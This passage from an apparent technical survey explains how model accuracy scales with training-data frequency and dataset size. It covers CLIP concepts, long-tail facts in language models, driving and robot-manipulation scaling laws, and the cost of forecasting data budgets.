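CLIP models learn by matching pictures from the web with their captions. A trained model can then classify a new picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The training data may contain thousands of examples of the class, although the name suggests it contains none.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training collections of roughly 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. The concepts came from 27 test datasets and were mostly objects, with some activities and scenes. The researchers then tested 34 models trained on these collections, of which ten were CLIP models and 24 generate pictures from text.

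The researchers reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contain each word. They tagged the pictures with a program called RAM++, keeping only tags it gave a probability of at least 0.7. The main count includes a captioned picture only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. Depending on the collection, 5 to 36 percent of pictures had no concept in common with their captions.

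### A nearly straight line across concepts

CLIP accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for one network design trained on four of the collections.

| Matching pictures of the concept | CC-3M (3 million pictures) | CC-12M (12 million) | YFCC-15M (15 million) | LAION-400M (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 4.3 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 51.8 |
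| 1 to 10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 52.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 57.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 70.7 |

From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by an average of 6 to 10 points for each tenfold increase in the count. The steps are uneven (5.2, 10.3 and 11.8 points in the smallest collection), so the line is only a rough summary.

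The trend also held when CLIP models had to find the right picture for a caption, and when software scored how attractive generated pictures were. Human ratings from an existing benchmark gave inconsistent trends for the picture generators, so Udandarao and colleagues ran their own study. Six people judged whether generated portraits of 360 public figures looked like the person named, and the scores again rose with the logarithm of the name's frequency.

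The counts are least reliable at the two extremes. Accuracy sometimes dipped for the most common concepts, many of which have ambiguous names, such as "watch", "bear" and "bridge". The LAION-400M model did as well on concepts with no matching pictures as on those with up to ten. Either the search missed many examples or the model could recognize things it had never seen under that name. Udandarao and colleagues left the zero counts out of their main plots, but found the same trend when they included them.

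### Near-copies, synthetic pictures and rare concepts

A common concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could produce the trend by itself. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with a model trained on a collection of 200 million pictures that lacked the 50 million most similar to test pictures. Its accuracy was much lower but still rose linearly with the logarithm of the concept count. The linear trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

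They then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, with about 130,000 pictures. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet. The paper describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its results table includes much larger drops, such as one model's fall from 57.8 to 21.0 percent. The best model fell only from 83.4 to 71.9 percent. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models with higher ImageNet scores.

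Let It Wag! is hard partly because its concepts are rare, but also because many of its categories are particular species of bird or snake, or models of aircraft, that are difficult to tell apart however many examples a network has seen.

### Facts and the documents that mention them

Language models show a similar pattern with facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of quiz questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those that had around 10,000. That is about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

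A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted and found that 33 percent contained the answer and another 27 percent had some useful information. The number of documents containing both names was still a better predictor of accuracy than the number containing either one. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

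People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which makes it less likely that questions about obscure facts are simply harder.

### Experiments that change the frequency

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents cause the difference by training a language model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, which the first model already answered badly.

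This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it compares having all of them with having none, so it does not measure the effect of a tenfold increase. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but comparing those with questions whose documents remained would have been a better check.

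Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, changed how often subjects appeared in the training data without removing any entirely. They grouped similar training pictures, with group sizes ranging from under 1,000 to more than a million, and drew from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2, so a group 1,000 times as large supplied only about four times as many pictures. Compared with random sampling of the same number of pictures, this raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2 to 46.5 percent and on ImageNet from 66.2 to 69.2 percent.

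The collection contained no new pictures, so the gain came from showing the network rare kinds more often and common kinds less often. Like the deletion test, this experiment supports a causal effect of frequency but does not give the slope for a single concept, because it changed all the groups at once and the groups do not correspond exactly to named concepts.

### What averages hide

Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over concepts of similar frequency before plotting it, which can make a weak correlation look strong. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, over four such increases, and individual concepts typically lie 30 points above or below that trend. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of frequency is then only about 0.36. Averaging concepts of similar frequency in groups of 100 raises it to about 0.97.

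Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that a model's accuracy on an ImageNet class was only weakly related to how often the class appeared in the training data, and more weakly still for models trained on larger collections. Rare classes did worse on average, but accuracy varied widely among them. In YFCC-15M, 29 of the 1,000 classes appeared in fewer than ten captions. A CLIP model trained on that collection scored from 0 to 100 percent on those classes, and at least 50 percent on 12 of them.

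The choice of concepts may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Udandarao and colleagues combined 17 classification tests, including some on aircraft models and bird species, where the names are rare and the classes look alike. Including such tests would steepen the line even if frequency had no effect. Wen and colleagues found a weak relationship within ImageNet and a stronger one within tests on birds and flowers.

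CLIP's training task seems to be one reason it is resistant to uneven data. At each step it compares a picture only with the captions in a small batch, so most of the common classes are absent when it learns a rare one. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a similarly reduced choice of classes, it also became less biased towards common classes.

### Combinations of concepts

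The 4,029 concepts can form about 8 million pairs. If a network needed separate examples of every pair, it would need far more data than the counts of single concepts suggest.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that each appeared in the training data, but never together. The models matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as they matched photographs of familiar combinations. Their success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the objects' average frequency in the training data, until the best models approached a perfect score.

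Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favorable result. They measured how much more often two words appear together in captions than chance would predict:

ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the frequency of the pair, and p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the separate words. Dividing by the separate frequencies removes most of the effect of rare words. On 200,000 generated pictures, a CLIP model's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest values than for the 5 percent with the highest. Larger models trained on the same data barely reduced the gap, from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into an ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

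The two results are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues called a combination new if its objects had never all appeared together in the training data, so a photograph of four objects could count as new even if every pair was familiar. Their photographs also showed ordinary scenes, whereas Qu and Xie deliberately included unlikely ones. CLIP models can evidently recognize familiar objects in new combinations, but they lose accuracy when the combination is unusual.

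### Newer language models

Kandpal and colleagues also found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. Later work suggests that such a trend should not be extrapolated so far.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted an S-curve:

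quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = a log P + b log S + c

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. In the middle of the curve, quality rises almost linearly with the logarithm of S, by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each tenfold increase in S. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation. S only approximates how often the topic appears in the training data, and a topic with a million papers also has many more correct answers than one with fifty.

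Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate storing a fact from being able to recall it. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the fact when given the original passage up to that point. To count as knowing the fact, it also had to answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones.

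GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the leading models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, and the rate for obscure facts was only a few percentage points lower than for popular ones. But the models could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when they answered without first working through intermediate steps, and the gap between popular and obscure facts often exceeded 25 percentage points. Reasoning first let the models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

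The pattern persists in newer models, but for these facts it mostly concerns recall, so adding training text on an obscure subject is not the only way to improve answers about it. Wikipedia is a favorable case because developers are likely to include it in training. Models may still lack facts that appear only on little-read websites.

### From concepts to a learning curve

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data for each equal gain in accuracy. This conclusion is about increasing the amount of data, but their main evidence compares concepts that appear more or less often in the same data. This is like studying how a child grows by measuring children of different ages on one day. In the Google experiment, Sun and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each amount of data.

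The two kinds of curve would agree under strong assumptions. Let concept i make up a share p_i of the training examples and a share w_i of the test cases. With n training examples, the network sees the concept about p_i n times. If the error on every concept is a − b ln(p_i n), with the same a and b, the total error is

error = Σ w_i [a − b ln(p_i n)] = (a − b Σ w_i ln p_i) − b ln n

The part in round brackets does not depend on n, so the learning curve is log-linear and has the same slope as the line across concepts.

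This assumes that concepts are equally difficult and that examples of one concept do not help with another. The table of CLIP results contradicts the second assumption. On concepts with 10 to 100 matching pictures, the model trained on 3 million pictures was 17 percent accurate, while the one trained on 400 million was 57 percent accurate. The collections differ in quality as well as size, but much of the gain probably comes from pictures of other concepts.

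A line across concepts can therefore understate the value of a larger dataset. A concept with 10 to 100 matching pictures in the smallest collection would have roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in one about 130 times as large. The table's entries for these two cases are 17 and 71 percent, a gain of about 25 points per tenfold increase in data. The line across concepts within the smallest collection rises by only about 9 points per tenfold increase.

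The two curves can also differ in shape. For Hutter's memorizing program, accuracy on a concept jumps from 0 to 100 percent with the first example, yet the program's learning curve can be a smooth power law.

An experiment could measure both curves by training the same network design on random subsets of different sizes from one collection and recording its accuracy on every concept. Tracking one concept as the subsets grow would give its learning curve, and comparing concepts within one subset would give the line across concepts. Wen and colleagues did part of this with subsets of a captioned web image collection. As the subsets grew, overall accuracy rose and the link between accuracy and class frequency weakened, so a line measured across concepts at one size may not hold at another.

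## Tests in driving and robotics

Most of the errors described so far were measured on separate test cases, where a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. When a car or robot acts, it changes what its cameras see next. Engineers therefore test such systems in two ways. An open-loop test compares the network's predictions with a recording of what a person did, and the predictions don't affect the recording. A closed-loop test lets the network steer, in a simulator or in the real world, and counts its failures. Open-loop tests cost less, but a data budget for a working system needs the curve that shows how closed-loop failures change with the amount of training data.

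### Sixteen to 8,192 hours of driving

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to imitate human drivers. They used ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings, each twice the size of the one before and containing all the smaller ones. The recordings came from more than ten countries, and the test recordings came from different areas than the training recordings. The network received one image from a front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and an instruction if the car was about to turn or change lanes. It predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The main measure of error was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions at the end of the three seconds.

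The researchers considered four curves, none of them logarithmic: a plain power law, a power law with a floor, one that bends towards a plateau at large datasets, and one that also flattens near the error of an untrained network. They fitted each curve to the six smallest datasets and kept the one that best predicted the errors on the next two. For overall error, this was the power law with a floor. They then refitted the chosen curves to all results up to 2,048 hours and used them to predict how much data would be needed to reach the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours.

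| Type of driving | Forecast where 4,096 hours were needed | Forecast where 8,192 hours were needed |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,593 | 4,793 |
| Lane keeping | 2,609 | 4,931 |
| Lane changes | 2,879 | 10,000 |
| Turns | 1,961 | 2,789 |

Seven of the eight forecasts were too low, although they extended only two to four times beyond the fitted data. The worst forecast, for turns, was too low by a factor of almost three. Turns made up only about 5 percent of the recordings and lane changes 3 percent.

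### How the floor drives the forecast

Fitted to all ten datasets, with h the number of hours and the error at 16 hours set to 1, the curve for all driving is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 h^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours this curve gives an error of 0.581, only 0.038 above the floor. If the curve holds, more driving could reduce the error by at most 6.6 percent, and a 5 percent reduction would require removing about three quarters of that 0.038. The table compares the forecasts by Naumann and colleagues with those from a power law without a floor, drawn through the errors measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours (0.936 and 0.912 meters).

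| Improvement in total error | Share of reducible error to remove | Further hours, published forecast | Further hours, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 3% | 46% | 29,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 76% | 273,000 | 24,000 |

The floor barely changes the forecast for a 1 percent improvement, but it multiplies the forecast for a 5 percent improvement by 11. A log-linear curve through the same two measurements would give about 22,000 hours, so choosing between a logarithm and a power law affects the forecast far less here than the choice of floor.

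Part of the error floor must come from the task itself, because a single image often can't show whether a driver is about to brake. But part of it comes from the network. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their 18-million-parameter network with a 31-million-parameter one, the larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less than the smaller one needed. It therefore makes sense to try a larger network before collecting 273,000 hours of driving.

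The training schedule may also have flattened the end of the curve. Training made more passes over smaller datasets, from 20 for the smallest to four for 4,096 hours and two for 8,192 hours. The last doubling therefore added new recordings but no extra training steps.

### A car that leaves the road every kilometer

Naumann and colleagues then tested their networks in a realistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic. The distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area rose as the training data grew to 256 hours, then leveled off at about one kilometer, although prediction error on the fitted curve fell by another 16 percent between 256 and 8,192 hours. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

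They attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, where the network drifts into situations its training data did not contain. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show very little of what to do near the edge. A small steering error takes the car slightly off center, where the network has seen fewer examples and is more likely to make another error.

A simple worst case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, an open-loop test would record about εT mistakes, because the recording puts the car back on course each time. A closed-loop test would record about

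εT²/2

as long as εT is small. In a 30-second drive with ten decisions a second and ε at one in 10,000, that is 0.03 mistakes in the open-loop test and 4.5 in the closed-loop test.

This compounding makes failures more frequent, but it does not by itself produce a plateau, since halving ε would halve both numbers. A plateau also requires the network to stop improving at driving when the car is off center. That is plausible, because recoveries are a tiny share of ordinary driving no matter how many hours are recorded, and by the arguments about rare cases, the network should learn them slowly. The error measure may also contribute, because it counts a meter too far forward the same as a meter to the side, although only the sideways error takes a car out of its lane.

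### Half a million hours at Waymo

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo found no such plateau in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and trained 84 networks of 0.9 to 118 million parameters to predict the movements of up to eight road users, including the Waymo car, over the next 11 seconds. For the closed-loop tests, they gave networks of different sizes brief further training to follow a planned route, then ran them in 30-second simulated scenes in which some road users reacted to the car.

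A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as a power law towards a constant, along with the open-loop error.

However, the horizontal axis of that curve is computing power, and Baniodeh and colleagues increased network size and training data together. They estimate that the best use of ten times the computing power is a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. A planner therefore cannot use the curve to work out how many failures another 100,000 hours of driving would prevent. The measurements also span little more than a hundredfold range of computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues say that a parabola fitted their open-loop distance errors better than a power law, and that confirming a law would take a much wider range.

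They suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between the two kinds of test because they compared networks of different designs. That can't explain the NVIDIA plateau, since Naumann and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied the data. Differences between the Waymo and NVIDIA systems seem a more likely explanation. Waymo's network receives the positions of vehicles, people and lane lines from separate software, so its input is much the same in simulation as on a real road, while NVIDIA's has to interpret artificial camera images. Waymo's network also receives the previous five seconds of movement. Before each action it generates 128 possible plans and picks one close to the others, which should filter out some stray errors.

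The two tests also measured different things. NVIDIA's consisted of two lane-keeping scenarios, while Waymo's used varied scenes and counted unusual progress as a failure even if nothing dangerous happened. Waymo's result shows that closed-loop driving can keep improving with scale, but part of the improvement may come from matching human pace more closely rather than crashing less.

### Safety scores that slow down

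*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tested networks trained on 10,000 to 4 million short driving demonstrations. The largest set amounted to about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so halving it takes about 40 times the data. In closed-loop tests on 100 simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings, scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but their growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

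Zheng, Yang and colleagues suspect that small improvements in the predicted path stop mattering for safety in most scenes, and that further gains must therefore come from the scenes where the car still does badly. They tested this on two rare maneuvers, keeping the total amount of data constant. Increasing the number of examples of a lane change near a side road from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error on that maneuver by a third. Increasing the number of examples of joining a main road from 643 to 2,569 cut the error there by about a quarter.

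If the lane change followed the overall power law, cutting its error by a third through general collection would take about eight times the whole dataset of 2 million, or roughly 15 million extra demonstrations. The targeted collection took about 17,000. This strongly supports choosing what to record, although Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured the gain only in open-loop error.

### Noticing the other car too late

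Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside the networks for the cause of the failures. They trained small imitation networks on 100 to 80,000 recorded scenes and tested them in simulation. As the number of training scenes rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of cars that left the road fell from 35 to 6.7 percent, and the share that hit another vehicle fell from 18 to 7.3 percent. At 80,000 scenes, the shares were 6.5 and 7.3 percent.

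They compared this with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error in the simulator. With 10,000 scenes, 3.4 percent of its cars left the road and 2.3 percent hit another vehicle. Drift would explain the difference, because a network that practices by driving is trained on the results of its own mistakes. But reinforcement learning also trained the network directly to reach its destination, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift. The imitation network's fixed size of 1.4 million parameters may also have contributed to its plateau.

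Jeon and colleagues examined what the networks predicted about other vehicles by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, to decode those vehicles' future positions from the networks' internal activations. Before a collision, the signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to brake or swerve. More data helped the imitation network filter out distant vehicles, but the network still did not reliably identify those about to come closer.

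Jeon and colleagues also changed the internal numbers directly, either to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle or to put that vehicle in the car's path. The imitation network's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases. The planning part can evidently respond to a hazard, at least sometimes, if the network represents it early enough. Recordings in which almost nothing dangerous happens do little to train the network to represent hazards early.

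### The data cost of a tighter fit

Prediction error can be misleading in robotics too. EgoScale's robots did better as prediction loss fell, but *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that error on recorded movements often did not match performance on a real robot. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often a simulated robot arm completed its task. One task was to push a square peg into a square hole. The experiments varied the number of demonstrations N and the tolerance P, which here is the clearance between peg and hole in millimeters.

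At each tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in N, but the exponent shrank as the fit tightened, from 0.72 at a clearance of 10 mm to 0.19 at 4 mm. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and 38 times as many at 4 mm.

Xu and colleagues then asked how many demonstrations a fixed success rate requires at each tolerance, and fitted

log N = m/(P − c) + n

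Here m and n are constants that depend on the success rate (this n is not the training set size), and c is the limit precision, the tightest tolerance the whole system can approach. As P gets closer to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows exponentially with it. For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm. The published constants are consistent with one another only if the logarithms are base 2, so the following numbers use base 2.

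| Clearance P | Exponent of failure rate | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 7,300 | 28 million |

Most of the last column is extrapolation. Xu and colleagues describe training sets of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations as typical, and they used the failure-rate power laws to estimate how many demonstrations a higher success rate would require. The precision formula fits those estimates very well, with an R² of at least 0.968 for the peg, but this partly shows that one fitted formula agrees with another. The direct evidence is the shrinking exponent. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fitted failure rate is about 14 percent at 10 mm and 60 percent at 4 mm.

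The limit c depends on the equipment and the teaching. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, which would leave a 4 mm task almost out of reach. Changing the teacher lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original teacher, a computer script, paused at the hole to make two corrections and succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 mm. The new script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. The original script's corrections had made its demonstrations ambiguous, because similar views could lead to different movements. For a robot near its limit, a better camera or clearer demonstrations may therefore help more than any practical amount of extra data.

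### Many places, few repetitions

Robots in open settings such as homes must cope with rooms and objects they have never seen. Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, always with new objects or in new places. On tasks such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of different training environments and objects. More demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping.

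*HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews these results and puts the plateau at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. With one object per environment, the pouring score rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four objects in each of the sixteen environments, the score was 0.73. The total number of demonstrations predicted performance poorly. For a learning curve of this kind, n should be the number of environments and objects, and a data budget set in hours or demonstrations may be spent on repetition.

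Lin and colleagues used the finding to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people gathered enough demonstrations in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time in eight new environments.

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with a system that draws a box around the target object in the robot's camera image. They trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 kinds of object and compared how well four formulas fitted the shortfall from a perfect score. A logarithm fitted better than a power law for putting rubbish in a bin (R² of 0.964 against 0.944), but much worse for fetching drinks (0.869 against 0.992). An exponential curve fitted better than both on each task. This suggests that the benefit of variety levels off, though five points are too few to establish an exponential law. Wu and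 colleagues recommend about 16 kinds of object with 50 demonstrations each, which gave success rates of roughly 87 to 92 percent on four tasks.

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the institute Ai2, trained robots entirely in simulation and tested them on real objects. With the total fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, adding environments made little difference, and adding kinds of object soon stopped helping on the real robot. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000, with the same environments and objects, helped.

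The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies started with different amounts of variety. Each simulated environment had several rooms, and the software varied the lighting, surfaces and camera positions, so even the smallest set of environments contained a lot of variety. Lin and colleagues started from a single real room. Adding variety probably helps most when there is little of it, and after that more demonstrations become useful again. The real-robot results in *MolmoB0T* are also imprecise. Each network was tested only 30 times, so a success rate near 50 percent could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction.

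Variety in the movements themselves helps less reliably. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that this variety helps imitation up to a point and then hurts it. That fits the peg experiment, where extra corrective movements made the demonstrations harder to learn from.

All these robot curves describe networks that learn a task by adjusting their parameters. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) instead gave a few demonstrations to an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent turned the demonstrations into reusable procedures and carried them out with existing robot tools, without changing any model's parameters. The system completed 99.9 percent of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tests, and 92.4 percent in a version with altered conditions. A new task can therefore need few demonstrations when earlier training has already supplied most of the necessary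 skills, although that earlier training also required a lot of data.

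## What a target error costs

A planner can calculate a data budget from a learning curve, a target error and a price per example. The result depends heavily on the curve's exponent and error floor, which small pilots measure poorly. Very reliable systems also need a separate testing budget, because someone has to show that they fail as rarely as intended.

### From 8 percent error to 1 percent

Suppose a company's image classifier gets 8 percent of test pictures wrong after training on 100,000 labeled pictures, and the company wants 1 percent. It assumes a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.35, in line with the values that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. By the cost rule, cutting the error eightfold multiplies the data by

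8^(1/0.35) ≈ 380

so the company needs about 38 million labeled pictures. The table prices them at an assumed 10 cents per label and varies the exponent and the floor.

| Assumption | Labeled pictures needed | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.40, no floor | 18 million | $1.8 million |
| Exponent 0.35, no floor | 38 million | $3.8 million |
| Exponent 0.30, no floor | 102 million | $10 million |
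| Exponent 0.35, floor of 0.5% | 230 million | $23 million |

If the error floor is 0.5 percent, the reducible error has to fall from 7.5 percentage points to 0.5, a factor of 15 instead of the 8 needed with no floor. With a floor of 0.9 percent, reaching the target would take nearly 20 billion pictures.

Most of the money goes on cutting the error from 2 percent to 1. If the error has no floor, the company needs about 720,000 pictures to reach 4 percent, 5.2 million to reach 2 percent and 38 million to reach 1 percent. Getting from 8 percent to 2 costs about $500,000, and getting from 2 to 1 costs another $3.3 million.

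Ten cents might pay for a quick category label, but detailed labels cost more. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, report that outlining one object takes 15 to 40 seconds. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, outlining the cars in a street scene with ten of them costs $0.63 to $1.67, and 38 million such scenes cost $24 million to $63 million.

### What a small pilot can tell

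The company would normally have to estimate the exponent from its own smaller training runs. If the true exponent is 0.35, a network trained on 10,000 pictures has an error of 17.9 percent. If the company measures this error and the 8 percent error on separate test sets of 10,000 pictures each, chance differences between the test sets are enough to give the forecast a 95 percent range of about 18 million to 82 million pictures. That is almost as wide as the range between exponents of 0.40 and 0.30.

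The choice of formula makes a much bigger difference. A log-linear curve through the same two measurements reaches 1 percent error at about 510,000 pictures, where the power law still gives 4.5 percent. These errors are easy to tell apart, so the company could test the log-linear forecast by buying 410,000 more labels for $41,000 before it commits to millions.

Mahmood and colleagues simulated this kind of staged collection on seven image tasks, from classifying small pictures to mapping the surroundings of a car. They usually started with 10 percent of a dataset, trained networks on up to ten subsets of it, and fitted four curves to the scores. The curves were a power law with an added constant, a logarithm, and two that level off as data grows, an arctangent and what they call an algebraic root. They used each curve to estimate how much data they would need to reach a target score. After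 each round of collection, they refitted the curves with the new score included and estimated again.

A curve that predicted accuracy well could still give a poor estimate of how much data was needed. When fitted to a pilot of about 125,000 ImageNet images, the arctangent curve predicted accuracy at larger sizes with a typical error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But its estimate for reaching 67 percent accuracy was about 4.5 million images, when 900,000 were enough.

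Small errors in predicted accuracy become large errors in the data estimate because learning curves are nearly flat where planners use them. The error in the data estimate is roughly the error in predicted accuracy divided by the slope of the curve. If accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in data, a prediction that is 1 point too low raises the estimated requirement by 26 percent, and one that is 3 points too low doubles it. If a fitted curve levels off just above the target, the estimate can be almost arbitrarily large. Even when Mahmood and colleagues fitted the curves to 600,000 images, errors of 1 to 6 points in accuracy led to errors of 120,000 to 310,000 images in the estimate.

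### Several rounds and a safety margin

Most of the curves were too optimistic, as were seven of NVIDIA's eight driving forecasts. On five of the six tasks in the main comparison, a planner who used the power law and collected data only once would have gathered 43 to 58 percent of the data needed to reach the target where the method fell furthest short. With five rounds of collection, that share rose to between 85 and 100 percent.

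To close the remaining gap, Mahmood and colleagues aimed for a score slightly above the target. They set the margin just large enough for the method to reach every target on CIFAR-10, then used it on the other tasks. With this margin and five rounds of collection, using the power law, the logarithm or the algebraic root meant collecting between about 1 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. The logarithm did nearly as well as the power law, and no formula was best on every task. The margin was risky with only one round, and on one driving task, using it with the power law meant collecting about 25 times too much data.

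These results support buying data in stages, but they do not show that anyone can forecast the need for 38 million pictures in the example. The simulations only tested targets that needed at most ten times the pilot's data, all within the existing datasets, while the company has to extrapolate to 380 times the size of its pilot. The margin also has to be set differently for targets near 100 percent accuracy. Adding more than one point to a 99 percent target would mean aiming above 100 percent. The company could instead plan for an error of 0.8 percent, which would nearly double the data requirement if the exponent is 0.35.

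A planner may also want to know early whether more data can reach the target at all. Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018), in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*, split the error into variance and bias. Variance comes from differences between classifiers trained on different samples, and it usually shrinks as the samples grow. Bias is how far the classifiers' average answer is from the truth, and it tends to change less, so the bias in a pilot gives a rough estimate of the error floor. Across ten learning methods, predictions made this way correlated very strongly with the errors after training on the full datasets. The estimate may be too pessimistic for a neural network that grows with its training set, since a larger network can have a lower bias.

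### A forecast of computing costs, and its revision

Training also costs money. The computation for one training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of examples. If the company's network grows in proportion to its data, training on 380 times as many pictures takes about 145,000 times as much computation.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used this relationship to estimate the minimum computing needed to reduce error. In standard learning theory, error falls at best as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data and at least 16 times the computing. They compared this limit with results from 1,058 papers. On ImageNet, the computing capacity of the training hardware rose as about the 14th power of 1/error, so each halving of the error took about 16,000 times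 as much capacity.

They extended this trend to lower error rates and estimated the cost of the required computing in dollars. In 2022 Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer results, so part of the original forecast can be checked. The costs in the table are rounded to powers of ten.

| ImageNet | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Best error rate at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
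| Estimated cost of that error rate | $1 million | $1 million |
| Forecast cost of 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Forecast cost of 1% error | $10^20 | $10^16 |

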